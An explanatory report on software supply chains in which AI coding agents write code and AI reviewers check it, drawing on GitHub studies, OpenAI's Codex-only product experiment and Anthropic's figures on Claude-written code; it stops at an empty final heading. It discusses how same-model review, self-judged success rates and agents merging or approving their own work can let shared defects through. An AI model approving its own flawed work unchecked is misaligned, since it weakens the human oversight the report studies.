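# Software supply chains in which AI-generated code is reviewed by AI

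## What a software supply chain is and where AI now writes and checks code

A software supply chain is the series of steps that turns source code into a program on somebody's phone or computer, along with all the code by other people that the program includes. Hardly any software has a single author. A small company's website may depend on hundreds of free packages written by strangers, and a mistake or malicious code in any of them can affect the website's customers.

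For most of the history of software, people wrote code and other people checked it. AI models now do both. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes to software with little step-by-step direction. An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or asks for corrections. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) lists Devin, Cursor and Claude Code among the products that write code, CodeRabbit and Sourcery among those that review it, and Copilot and OpenAI Codex among those that do either. A closed loop is an arrangement in which AI both writes and reviews a change, whether or not a human also reviews it. The obvious worry about a closed loop is shared failure, in which two supposedly separate writers or checkers both produce or both miss the same defect.

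### From source code to user

Much of the vocabulary here comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. In an invented example of how the parts fit together, a pottery studio takes class bookings through a small web application, and customers have asked for a button that adds a class to their phone's calendar.

The studio's developer keeps the application's source code, the text that programmers write and read, in a repository, which stores every version and records who changed what. The developer writes the new code on a branch, a separate line of development, so that the live site stays unchanged. The new code looks up a booking by its number and turns its date, time and address into a calendar file.

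Calendar files are fiddly, mostly because of time zones, so the developer uses an existing package to handle them. The package becomes a dependency, which is software written by others that the program needs to work. It comes from a registry, a public store of packages such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The calendar package is a direct dependency because the developer chose it. It needs a second package with time-zone rules, which needs a third for reading dates. These are indirect dependencies, and the developer may never learn their names. Each package has its own authors and its own supply chain. SLSA calls dependencies "highly recursive" for this reason, and notes that many organisations produce or use thousands of packages. The registry matches each package name to a file, so anyone who controls that match can choose what the studio installs next.

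The developer now opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that waits for checks and review. The pull request shows the lines the change adds and removes. For the calendar package, those lines may be little more than a name and a version number, with none of the package's code.

Automated tests run next. One logs in as a made-up customer, presses the button and checks that the date in the file matches the date of the class. After the test passes, a colleague reads the change, asks a question and approves it, and the developer merges it into the main version of the code. A build system then fetches that version and all its packages and assembles the files that will run. It may also issue a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the software, and a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components. The last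 step is release, when the studio's server switches to the new version and customers start using the button. If the developer had been writing a package instead of a website, release would have meant publishing it to a registry, where other developers could make it a dependency of their programs.

### Where AI comes in and where people drop out

AI can take part at almost every one of these steps, and at most of them a person can be missing.

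| Step | What AI may do | Where a human may be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | A coding agent writes it from a one-sentence request | Nobody reads the code as it takes shape |
| Adding a dependency | The agent picks a package and version and installs them | Nobody on the team has looked at the package |
| Testing | The agent writes the tests for its own code | Nobody decides what the tests should cover |
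| Review | An AI reviewer comments, approves or asks for corrections | The only approval comes from a model |
| Merge | An agent merges once the checks pass | Nobody presses the button |
| Build and release | An agent may write the scripts that control them | Ordinary automation often runs both unattended |
| Repair | An agent finds a flaw and writes the patch | The patch goes through the same steps, with the same gaps |

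One risk in the second row is that a coding agent can install packages or run commands as a side effect of its work unless its operator confines it (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*). A bad package may therefore run on the developer's machine before there is a pull request to review.

It is harder to say how often code gets no human review. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, 8.8 percent of the agent-written pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could identify had an AI review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at human review of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But the human who examined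 the code was often the person who had set the agent to work. That person was the only one to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, compared with a corresponding 21.5 percent for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author.

AI review is already routine inside companies. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of these, 93 percent had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82 percent had used AI for review themselves. Elsewhere, the company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from the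 Linux distribution Debian and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change.

### What human review was for

In their classic study of code review, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft, observed 17 people at work and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motive for 44 percent of the programmers, but only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, and twice as many dealt with tidying the code. Most of the defect comments were about small logic errors, and only five comments in the whole sample were about security. Comparisons of AI review with human review should take this modest human record into account.

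Bacchelli and Bird attributed the shortfall to reviewers' limited understanding of the code. Finding defects required a deeper understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and reviewers often lacked it. Of the programmers, 91 percent said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. A reviewer who knows the code can still ask a human author why a line is there, but asking a model is much less useful. Heander and colleagues note that a model's account of its reasoning may be made up after the fact, and that it presents risky and harmless passages with the same confidence, which gives the reviewer no indication of where to look more closely.

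Review also served purposes beyond checking individual changes. It spread knowledge of the code, so that more than one person could repair it, and it prevented anyone from altering the product in secret. Newman and colleagues found that some of these benefits had declined. Among developers who could compare review now with review before AI wrote code, 62 percent agreed that it felt less like mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. Developers were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase.

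In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 engineers and ran four focus groups, each of which held a peer review and then a review by a language model. Responsibility for the code passed from its author to the group in the peer reviews but not in the model reviews, because "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". The study is small and concerns how engineers feel, but the formal position is much the same. Tools cannot bear responsibility, as *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) observes, so humans remain accountable even when a model reviews the code.

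Security standards have relied on a second person to prevent one dishonest insider from changing a product alone. The highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements needs two "trusted persons" to agree to every change. A trusted person is by definition a human, so an AI reviewer cannot be one of the two. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies.

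*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents produce more code than people can read, so people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. It proposes that an independent agent review the code instead, with humans stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. The complaint about rubber-stamping has some support. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent of developers said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said they did so less often. The case for the remedy is weaker because it depends on the reviewing agent being independent of the one that wrote the code. If the two share a blind spot, neither will flag uncertainty, and no human will hear about the problem unless the change happens to cross the risk threshold.

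### Honest errors and deliberate attacks

Suppose the studio's new code looks up a booking by its number but mistakenly doesn't check that it belongs to the customer asking. Any customer could then see other people's names and class times. The test passes because the made-up customer asked for their own booking. The button also does what the request described, so review by a human or a model may miss the mistake.

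Heartbleed was an error of this kind. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a package that secures much of the web's traffic, and became public in 2014. Its author, Robin Seggelmann, had left out a check on a length. TechSpot quoted him as saying that the mistake "also slipped through the review process". Author and reviewer were both human, so shared failure predates AI. Newman and colleagues heard of a recent case in which an AI-written fix solved the problem at hand but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this regression, or damage to code that used to work, only after the merge.

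Suppose instead that the studio's own code is perfect, but somebody has slipped code for copying customer data into the latest version of the calendar package. The writer and the reviewer can both work carefully and still miss it, because the harmful code isn't in the change they are reading. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test system were using an unusual amount of computing power, and traced the cause to a backdoor in xz, a compression package that many Linux systems include. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that part of the backdoor was in the published release files but not in the project's repository. Even a careful reader of the repository would have missed that part. An attack can also be in the change itself. SLSA cites a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who added code that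 redirected funds, and suggests that review by a second person could have caught it.

Accidental flaws and planted ones can look the same from the outside. Some people suspected that intelligence agencies had planted Heartbleed, which Seggelmann denied, according to The Independent. But a reviewer needs to be judged differently on each kind. Accidental errors don't adapt, so a reviewer that catches nine in ten of them removes most of the harm, while an attacker looks for the kind of flaw the reviewer misses.

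### A model's opinion and a mechanical check

A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a machine, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. It gives the same result each time it checks the same code, and programmers know what it covers. It would have accepted the studio's faulty lookup, which breaks none of those rules. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected result for that input. If the agent that omitted the ownership check also writes the tests, it will probably omit a test for that check.

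Machine-checked proof goes further by showing that a property holds for every possible input. Someone states the property in a formal language, for instance that no customer ever receives another customer's booking. A proof checker then verifies each step of an argument that the code has this property. The checker rejects a wrong step whether a person or a model wrote the argument, but it cannot detect that a necessary property was never stated.

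An AI reviewer might read the request, infer that customers should see only their own bookings, and ask where the code ensures this. That ability is the main advantage of review by a model. But the model's approval doesn't rule out any defined list of faults, and the same model may object on one run and approve on the next. Complaints are easier to check than approvals, because a developer can often confirm a complaint with a test that fails. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54 percent said that AI comments failed to catch every important issue at least half the time, although 78 percent also thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews.

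Human review is also an opinion, but a human reviewer learned to program separately from the author, while an AI reviewer may have learned from much of the same text as the agent that wrote the code, or may be the same model. Same-model review is review by the model that wrote the code, in the same session or a new one. Cross-model review uses a different model. Cross-product review uses a different AI product, which doesn't guarantee a different model because two products can run on the same one. Developers already use several AI passes or several agents on one pull request and rate the practice highly, but some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed said the extra passes sometimes caught the same issues.

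### Four questions

The cases in the following sections bear on four questions.

1. When a model has written the code, how often does a model reviewer catch the mistake, and how often do both overlook something like the studio's missing ownership check?
2. Agents choose packages, and now and then they name a hallucinated package, one that did not exist when the model named it. What stops a malicious package before it runs, and does AI review play any part in that?
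3. What can provenance records prove about who or what wrote and checked a piece of software? SLSA defines source as something that persons directly wrote or reviewed, and code from a closed loop with no human in it does not fit that definition.
4. Does model diversity, the use of different models in one process in the hope that their errors differ, reduce shared failures? Two reviewers that each miss one fault in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their misses were independent, so how far from independent are they?

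## AI reviews of AI pull requests on public GitHub

Public GitHub is the easiest place to count closed loops, because anyone can read its pull requests and many agents leave a recognisable mark on theirs. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted them using CodAGE, a dataset of coding agents' activity there that draws on GHArchive, a log of public GitHub events. Their copy covers January 2024 to mid-April 2026, although many of the agents in it only appeared in early 2025. It excludes private repositories, and therefore most company code.

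### Telling who wrote what

GitHub has no field that shows whether a person or a model wrote a change. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out. Classifying pull requests by account name would therefore mislabel a great deal of agent work as human.

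Selvanayagam and Ghaleb first searched broadly, collecting 4,563,819 candidate pull requests, including those whose only link to an agent was the branch name. They then confirmed candidates using either a text signature or an account that only the vendor controls, such as CodeRabbit's. A text signature is a phrase or link that the product itself adds, such as the line in which Claude Code lists itself as a co-author. They required a text signature for some agents and accepted either kind of evidence for the rest.

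The second pass set aside 1,733,535 candidates, or 38 percent. For 96.9 percent of these, the only evidence of AI authorship was a branch name, which is weak because developers can name a branch whatever they like. Some of that code may still be AI-generated, since agents don't always add a signature and one common way of merging can strip it out.

AI reviewers are much easier to identify because the main ones post from vendor accounts. Of about 4.1 million review events, only 590 failed the test. The counts below are therefore minimums, but the percentages could be too high or too low. If all the rejected candidates were agent-written and none had an AI review, the share of agent-written pull requests with an AI review would drop from 8.8 to 5.4 percent.

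### Counts and growth

The second pass left 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both figures include 4,773 pull requests with both kinds of review. The researchers detected no AI reviewer for the other 2.58 million, but some of these may have had one that the researchers missed.

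Almost all of this activity is recent. Across public GitHub, 40 pull requests had a same-product review and 57 had a cross-product review in the first quarter of 2025. By the third quarter, the counts were 57,080 and 25,492. Much of the rise must reflect new products launching. Agarwal and colleagues report that Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests within two months of its release. The fourth-quarter figures are incomplete because GHArchive lagged by about three months, so the usable trend ends in September 2025.

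### Who reviews whom

The split between same-product and cross-product review varies widely depending on which product wrote the code. A pull request with both kinds of review appears in both columns.

| Product that wrote the code | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
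| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 | 91.8% |
| Google Jules | 0 | 478 | 0.0% |
| Sweep AI | 100 | 100 | 50.0% |

Copilot reviewing Copilot accounts for two thirds of the closed loops in the data. Without Copilot's pull requests, the two kinds of review are nearly even, at 41,703 and 37,754. Claims about same-product review on GitHub are therefore mostly about Copilot. Developers may not be actively choosing same-product review either, since Selvanayagam and Ghaleb note that it may come as part of an integrated workflow. Copilot was also the most common cross-product reviewer, and by far the most common cross-product pairing was Copilot reviewing Codex's pull requests.

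Google Jules has a share of zero because it writes pull requests but never appears in the data as a reviewer. Cursor's zero is harder to explain. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,791 AI review comments from 342 Python projects, and Cursor was one of only three products with enough comments to compare. Either Cursor was mostly reviewing human code or the signature rules missed some of its reviews. Claude Code's near-zero share is more plausible, because the same collection had only 28 comments from Claude.

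The split by product doesn't show whether the writer and reviewer used the same model, because two products can share a model, one product can run several, and public records rarely show which model was used. In 117 of the 45,269 cross-product cases, both products came from the same vendor, such as Google Jules and Google's Gemini Code Assist. *AgentLogs*, a public dataset covering 549,239 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent, has a field for the model used in each session, which could identify at least the writer's model for some pull requests.

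### Comment volume, comment type and speed

Four products had enough reviews of both their own pull requests and those by other products, and three of them left more comments on their own, on average. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. The averages for Devin were 1.80 and 1.09, and for Amazon Q 8.08 and 4.94. Codex averaged almost the same on both (0.89 and 0.91).

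A small number of pull requests with very many comments produce most of the gap, while typical pull requests in the two groups have similar numbers of comments. When one same-product and one cross-product review by Copilot are picked at random, the chance that the same-product review has more comments and the chance that it has fewer differ by only about 15 percentage points. The two groups of pull requests also differ in size, programming language and project, any of which could affect the number of comments. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that models review their own work more strictly or that same-product review is more thorough.

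*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,416 comments by reviewer bots on 4,532 agent-written pull requests, using GPT-5.1 to score each comment for relevance, clarity and conciseness. Pull requests with more comments tended to have lower average relevance scores (a correlation of −0.20) and to take longer to merge (0.19). These correlations are weak, and a large, messy change could plausibly cause both, but they are evidence against using the number of comments as a measure of quality.

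Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared the types of comments that a single reviewer, CodeRabbit, left on pull requests from different coding agents. CodeRabbit labels most of its comments by category. Of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests, 35.0 percent suggested restructuring code that already worked, compared with 10.5 percent on Copilot's. Suspected bugs made up 42.0 percent of the comments for Claude Code and 49.0 percent for Copilot. Nobody checked whether the suspected bugs were real, and developers may give the two agents different kinds of work, so these figures don't show which agent is better.

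The time to a first AI review depends mostly on which product does the reviewing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured how long pull requests waited for their first AI review. The median wait was 4.7 minutes when the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, and 1.2 minutes when a different product did. Copilot, with a median of 17.7 minutes, dominates the same-product group, while Gemini Code Assist, with a median of half a minute, appears only as a reviewer of other products' work. Usable timestamps were also available for 79.2 percent of the cross-product pairs but only 31.9 percent of the same-product ones. The slower same-product reviews are therefore weak evidence against the suspicion that products approve their own code with little scrutiny. Nor does a fast first comment show that a review was careless, because models process code quickly.

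### Whether a person looked as well

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so their data cannot show whether a pull request they counted as a closed loop also had a careful human reviewer.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied both AI and human reviewers in a smaller collection. They used 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), all from repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate a project's popularity). The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and 61.4 percent had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 58.8 percent had only AI reviewers, 10.1 percent had only human reviewers and 31.1 percent had both. About two-thirds of the pull requests reviewed by AI therefore had no human reviewer on record.

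By this count an AI reviewed 35 percent of the pull requests, about four times the share in CodAGE. Popular projects probably use AI reviewers more, but the difference also depends on how each study defines AI review. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by whether a person or an agent had written them, so an agent's replies on its own pull request may count as AI review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* uses the same 33,596 pull requests and reports that 24.2 percent had at least one formal review, by a human or an AI.

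In repositories with pull requests from both humans and AI agents, 71.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 65.5 percent of the humans' received some review. AI-only review was common for both, accounting for 57.6 percent of the reviewed agent pull requests and 52.9 percent of the reviewed human ones. The two groups differed more in review by humans alone, which was about three times as common for human-written code (25.2 percent against 8.1 percent).

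Even a human comment on a pull request may not amount to review. In these repositories, about a quarter of the human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written ones. The researchers classed the remaining comments as human review, including comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

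### How often anyone acts on the comments

Whether developers act on AI reviewers' comments is some evidence of whether those comments identify real problems. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this. It covers 278,790 review conversations, each about a specific block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. Some reviewers proposed replacement code that a developer could commit directly. The researchers counted a proposal as adopted if someone later changed the line it applied to, the new code was closer to the proposal than to the original, and the change stayed in the merged version. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of 88,011 proposals from AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of 25,673 from human reviewers.

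Those rates may not hold when AI reviews AI-written code, because nearly all the AI reviews in the study were of code that the researchers classed as human-written. Only 928 conversations had an AI on both sides, and in 94 percent of those the agent was reviewing its own code. In 30.9 percent of the 928, a person or an AI made a related change that stayed in the merged code, and no human joined the conversation. The corresponding figure for AI reviews of human-written code was 24.5 percent. Zhong and colleagues did not report a separate adoption rate for proposals on agent-written code, so the closest available figure is the 30.9 percent, which is a broader measure.

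That number has two further problems. First, the researchers identified writers by account name, so they would have counted pull requests that Codex, Cursor or Claude Code opened through a developer's account as human-written. The 928 are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample of agent-written code, and the "human-written" group contains an unknown amount of agent work. Second, when an agent reviews its own pull request, it may also make the correction. A change then shows that the agent agreed with itself, which is weaker evidence than a developer agreeing with the comment.

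Other studies cover AI review more generally, without separating out agent-written code. Their results range from about 1 percent to 71 percent, largely because they measure different things:

- *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) looked for changes to the code. Between 0.9 and 19.2 percent of valid AI comments led to one, depending on the tool, compared with 60 percent of valid human comments.
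- Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, looked at what developers wrote back to CodeRabbit. They accepted 36.4 percent of the comments and rejected 56.3 percent, but this covers only the 31,073 comments that got a reply, out of 332,693.
- Cynthia and colleagues mainly looked at whether a person had marked the discussion as resolved. By that standard 71 percent of AI comments were useful. However, a developer can click "resolve" on a comment just to get rid of it.

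The measures based on changes to the code seem the most informative, and AI comments do much worse than human ones on them. But a low adoption rate doesn't mean that most AI comments are wrong. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI proposals that someone had responded to. Of these, 28.7 percent were incorrect, but for another 24.0 percent the developer had fixed the code in a different way, which suggests that the reviewer had identified a real problem.

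*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) covers only agent-written code, though it measures merging rather than adoption. It found that 45.2 percent of 281 pull requests with only automated reviewers were merged, against 68.4 percent of 1,176 with only human reviewers, and concludes that AI reviewers should not replace human ones. This comparison is poor evidence for that conclusion, which may still be right. A maintainer who has no interest in a change will neither review nor merge it, whatever the AI reviewer wrote. Some of the "AI reviewers" were ordinary security scanners. A reviewer that stops bad code should also lower the merge rate. None of the pull requests with only automated reviewers had a formal approval, a limitation that GitHub has since relaxed for Copilot.

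### Defects that got through

None of these datasets includes the most important number, which is how many defects AI reviewers saw, or should have seen, and let through. Calculating it requires knowing which defects were in the code before review, but public records contain only the problems that somebody noticed.

The closest substitute is the number of repairs after merging. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests in popular projects for 30 days and looked for later pull requests that fixed problems the earlier ones had introduced. Two people labelled a sample of possible fixes and a model labelled the rest. One of the researchers checked a sample of the model's labels and found that 90 percent of the fixes it had identified were genuine. Of 4,505 agent-written pull requests, 4.5 percent needed such a fix. The odds of a fix were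 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes as for human-written ones in the same repositories over the same period (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This is decent evidence that agents' merged code needed somewhat more repair in the first half of 2025. It isn't evidence about AI review, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not separate the changes that an AI had reviewed from those that it had not. Even separating them wouldn't establish the effect of AI review, since teams may ask for more review of the changes that worry them most. The rate also probably underestimates defects, because a flaw like the studio's missing ownership check could go unnoticed for years. But it could be biased upward too, since agents wrote 69.6 percent of the fixes to their own code and may repair small things that a human would have left alone.

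In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects and found that some forms of AI-agent review were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality. They measured quality by the absence of certain warning signs in the process, such as changes of more than 500 lines or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's work. These are reasonable concerns, but a review can avoid all of them and still miss a bug.

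A controlled test can avoid the problem by starting from code with known faults. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a test in which two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, had to repair pull requests that broke known rules, with and without a review from Copilot. The test used 24 pull requests, with three runs of each per model. Copilot's review made no significant difference to how often the models repaired the violations, but the paper's own external feedback system raised the repair rate for both. The sample was small and the faults were of a particular kind. Copilot could read the projects' contributor guides but had no custom review instructions, so a team that wrote out its rules for the reviewer might get better results.

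## Company codebases written and reviewed by the company's own models

The GitHub counts leave out private repositories, so outsiders know about company code mostly from what companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a fair amount about tools they sell. OpenAI sells the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic sells Claude Code and an accompanying AI reviewer. Their numbers may still be right, but neither company has much reason to publicise a failed project, and both mix their measurements with opinion.

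### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team at OpenAI built a software product without writing any code themselves. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the scripts that build and release the product. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, it contained about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo doesn't say what the product does, but it was a beta version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside the company.

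Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so to review their share, an engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day. Zhong and colleagues treated any change of more than 500 lines as a warning sign for review.

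These are simple counts, and there is little reason to doubt them. Lopopolo's claim that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand is only the team's estimate, since nobody built the same product that way for comparison. The million lines are weak evidence of how much the team achieved, because an agent can easily write more code than a job needs.

An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and reviews it. Codex then asks other agents for further reviews, responds to their comments and repeats the process until every agent reviewer approves the change. Agents often merge it themselves. Humans may review a pull request but don't have to, and over time the team has handed almost all reviewing to agents. The team doesn't forbid human review, as StrongDM does, but many of the changes probably reached users without any human having read them.

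Lopopolo says GPT-5 wrote the first files but doesn't name the reviewing models, so the same model may have written and reviewed much of the code. The loop ends when all the reviewers approve, so if they miss the same kind of error as the writer, they will approve code containing it on the first pass.

### What the team checks instead

Much of the remaining checking is mechanical. The team divided the code for each area of the product into six layers, from basic data types to the screens that users see, and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. Linters, programs that scan code for rule violations, enforce this restriction along with tests of the code's structure. Other linters enforce naming conventions, file size limits and a standard log format. The team wrote the error messages to tell an agent that breaks a rule how to fix the problem.

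Like a compiler, a linter gives the same answer every time. Humans chose the rules, but Codex also wrote the linters, and if it misunderstood a rule, the faulty linter would let the same mistake through on every pull request. The rules Lopopolo lists are also mostly meant to keep the code orderly. The pottery studio's faulty booking lookup could be in the right layer, in a short, correctly named file, and still show customers each other's bookings.

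The team enabled Codex to run the product so that it could catch faults in behaviour. Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs and timings. An engineer can ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. When Codex fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the repaired version. These measurements and recordings are better evidence than a model's opinion of the code, at least for the behaviour that someone tested.

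The engineers still help decide what to try. They set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria (conditions that a change must meet) and check the results. When Codex gets stuck, they work out which tool or rule is missing and have Codex add it. Codex is supposed to call on a human only when a decision needs judgement, so it has to recognise such decisions.

*Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, discusses OpenAI's experiment. A harness is the set of rules, tools and checks around an agent. The commentary argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not aim to eliminate it. On that view, it would be sensible to have a human review changes to who can see which data, because a mistake there can pass every test and be hard to undo.

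In some cases the team also had Codex rewrite part of a public package instead of installing it. One example is a small helper for running several tasks at once, which now has tests covering all of its code. Rewriting removes an outside supplier who might make a mistake or turn malicious, but it also replaces widely used code with code that only Codex has written, tested and reviewed.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

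Early progress was slower than the team expected, which Lopopolo blames on missing tools and vague instructions. The team first put all its guidance for Codex into one large file, which left less room for the task, went out of date and was hard to check. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and an agent now regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code.

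The more serious problem was drift. Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so poor code spreads. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". At least some of it had presumably passed agent review, although the team relied more on human reviewers early on. If so, the agents both wrote and approved code that the engineers found unacceptable.

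The Friday clean-ups could not keep up, so the team wrote its preferences into the repository as rules. Background Codex tasks now look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. Most of these take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. Lopopolo gives no figures comparing the results with those of the Friday clean-ups.

Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but concedes that the policy would be irresponsible for a team with lower output. The argument is reasonable for faults that somebody notices quickly and can reverse, as most faults are in a beta with a few hundred users. It fails for a leak of customer data, because no later correction gets the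 data back.

Defects reached users. Lopopolo writes that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", and that the team turns bugs that users encounter into new documentation or rules. But Lopopolo doesn't say how many of these bugs there were, how serious they were or how many the agent reviewers had read and passed. The account therefore shows that a small team can run a working product this way for five months, but it provides very little evidence of how good the reviewing was. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment, and says the team doesn't know how the code will hold up over years.

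### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Anthropic's codebase differs because it is the main codebase of a large company and humans still approve the changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives Claude's share of the code up to May 2026. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports a later figure from the company's stock market prospectus, more than 90% in September.

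| Period | Claude's share | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Code merged into its codebase |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production that it could trace to Claude |
| Leaders' public estimates | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to its code |

The May figure is the most informative because Anthropic explains it. It is probably a little low, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary automation rather than human typing. Montoro points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution for the September figure, so it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human alterations.

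Anthropic published the September figure while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, a total of roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. A company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, so the September figure is unlikely to be invented. But because the figure relies on an undefined term, Anthropic could still have chosen a favourable way of counting.

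The figures for volume are harder to reconcile. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro reports that in the third quarter the daily average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have risen that fast. But a few people running very large numbers of agents can raise the average far above the typical engineer's figure, and the later figure may include unmerged code. Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

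Either figure implies far more code than the same engineers could once have read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every employee hour, and that human attention now limited what the agents could produce. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic still requires human approval, but that approval may therefore involve much less reading than in 2024.

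### Whether the code is any good

Anthropic supports its claim that Claude writes working code partly with a success rate for Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. If a Claude agent omitted the studio's ownership check and the user didn't notice, a Claude judge could easily record a success.

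Anthropic offers staff opinion on whether other engineers can understand and build on the code. Many of the staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and the researchers found no difference in how often people deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code. They acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Reverts are also a crude measure of defects, since people usually fix a bug with a small edit rather than undo the whole change. This may be why the result looks better for agents than the one from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who counted later fixes, though the Anthropic agents were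 also newer.

The most convincing example of working code comes from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody read all the fixes, but such a large drop in errors in a running system is strong evidence that they worked, and it doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment.

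### Findings and false alarms

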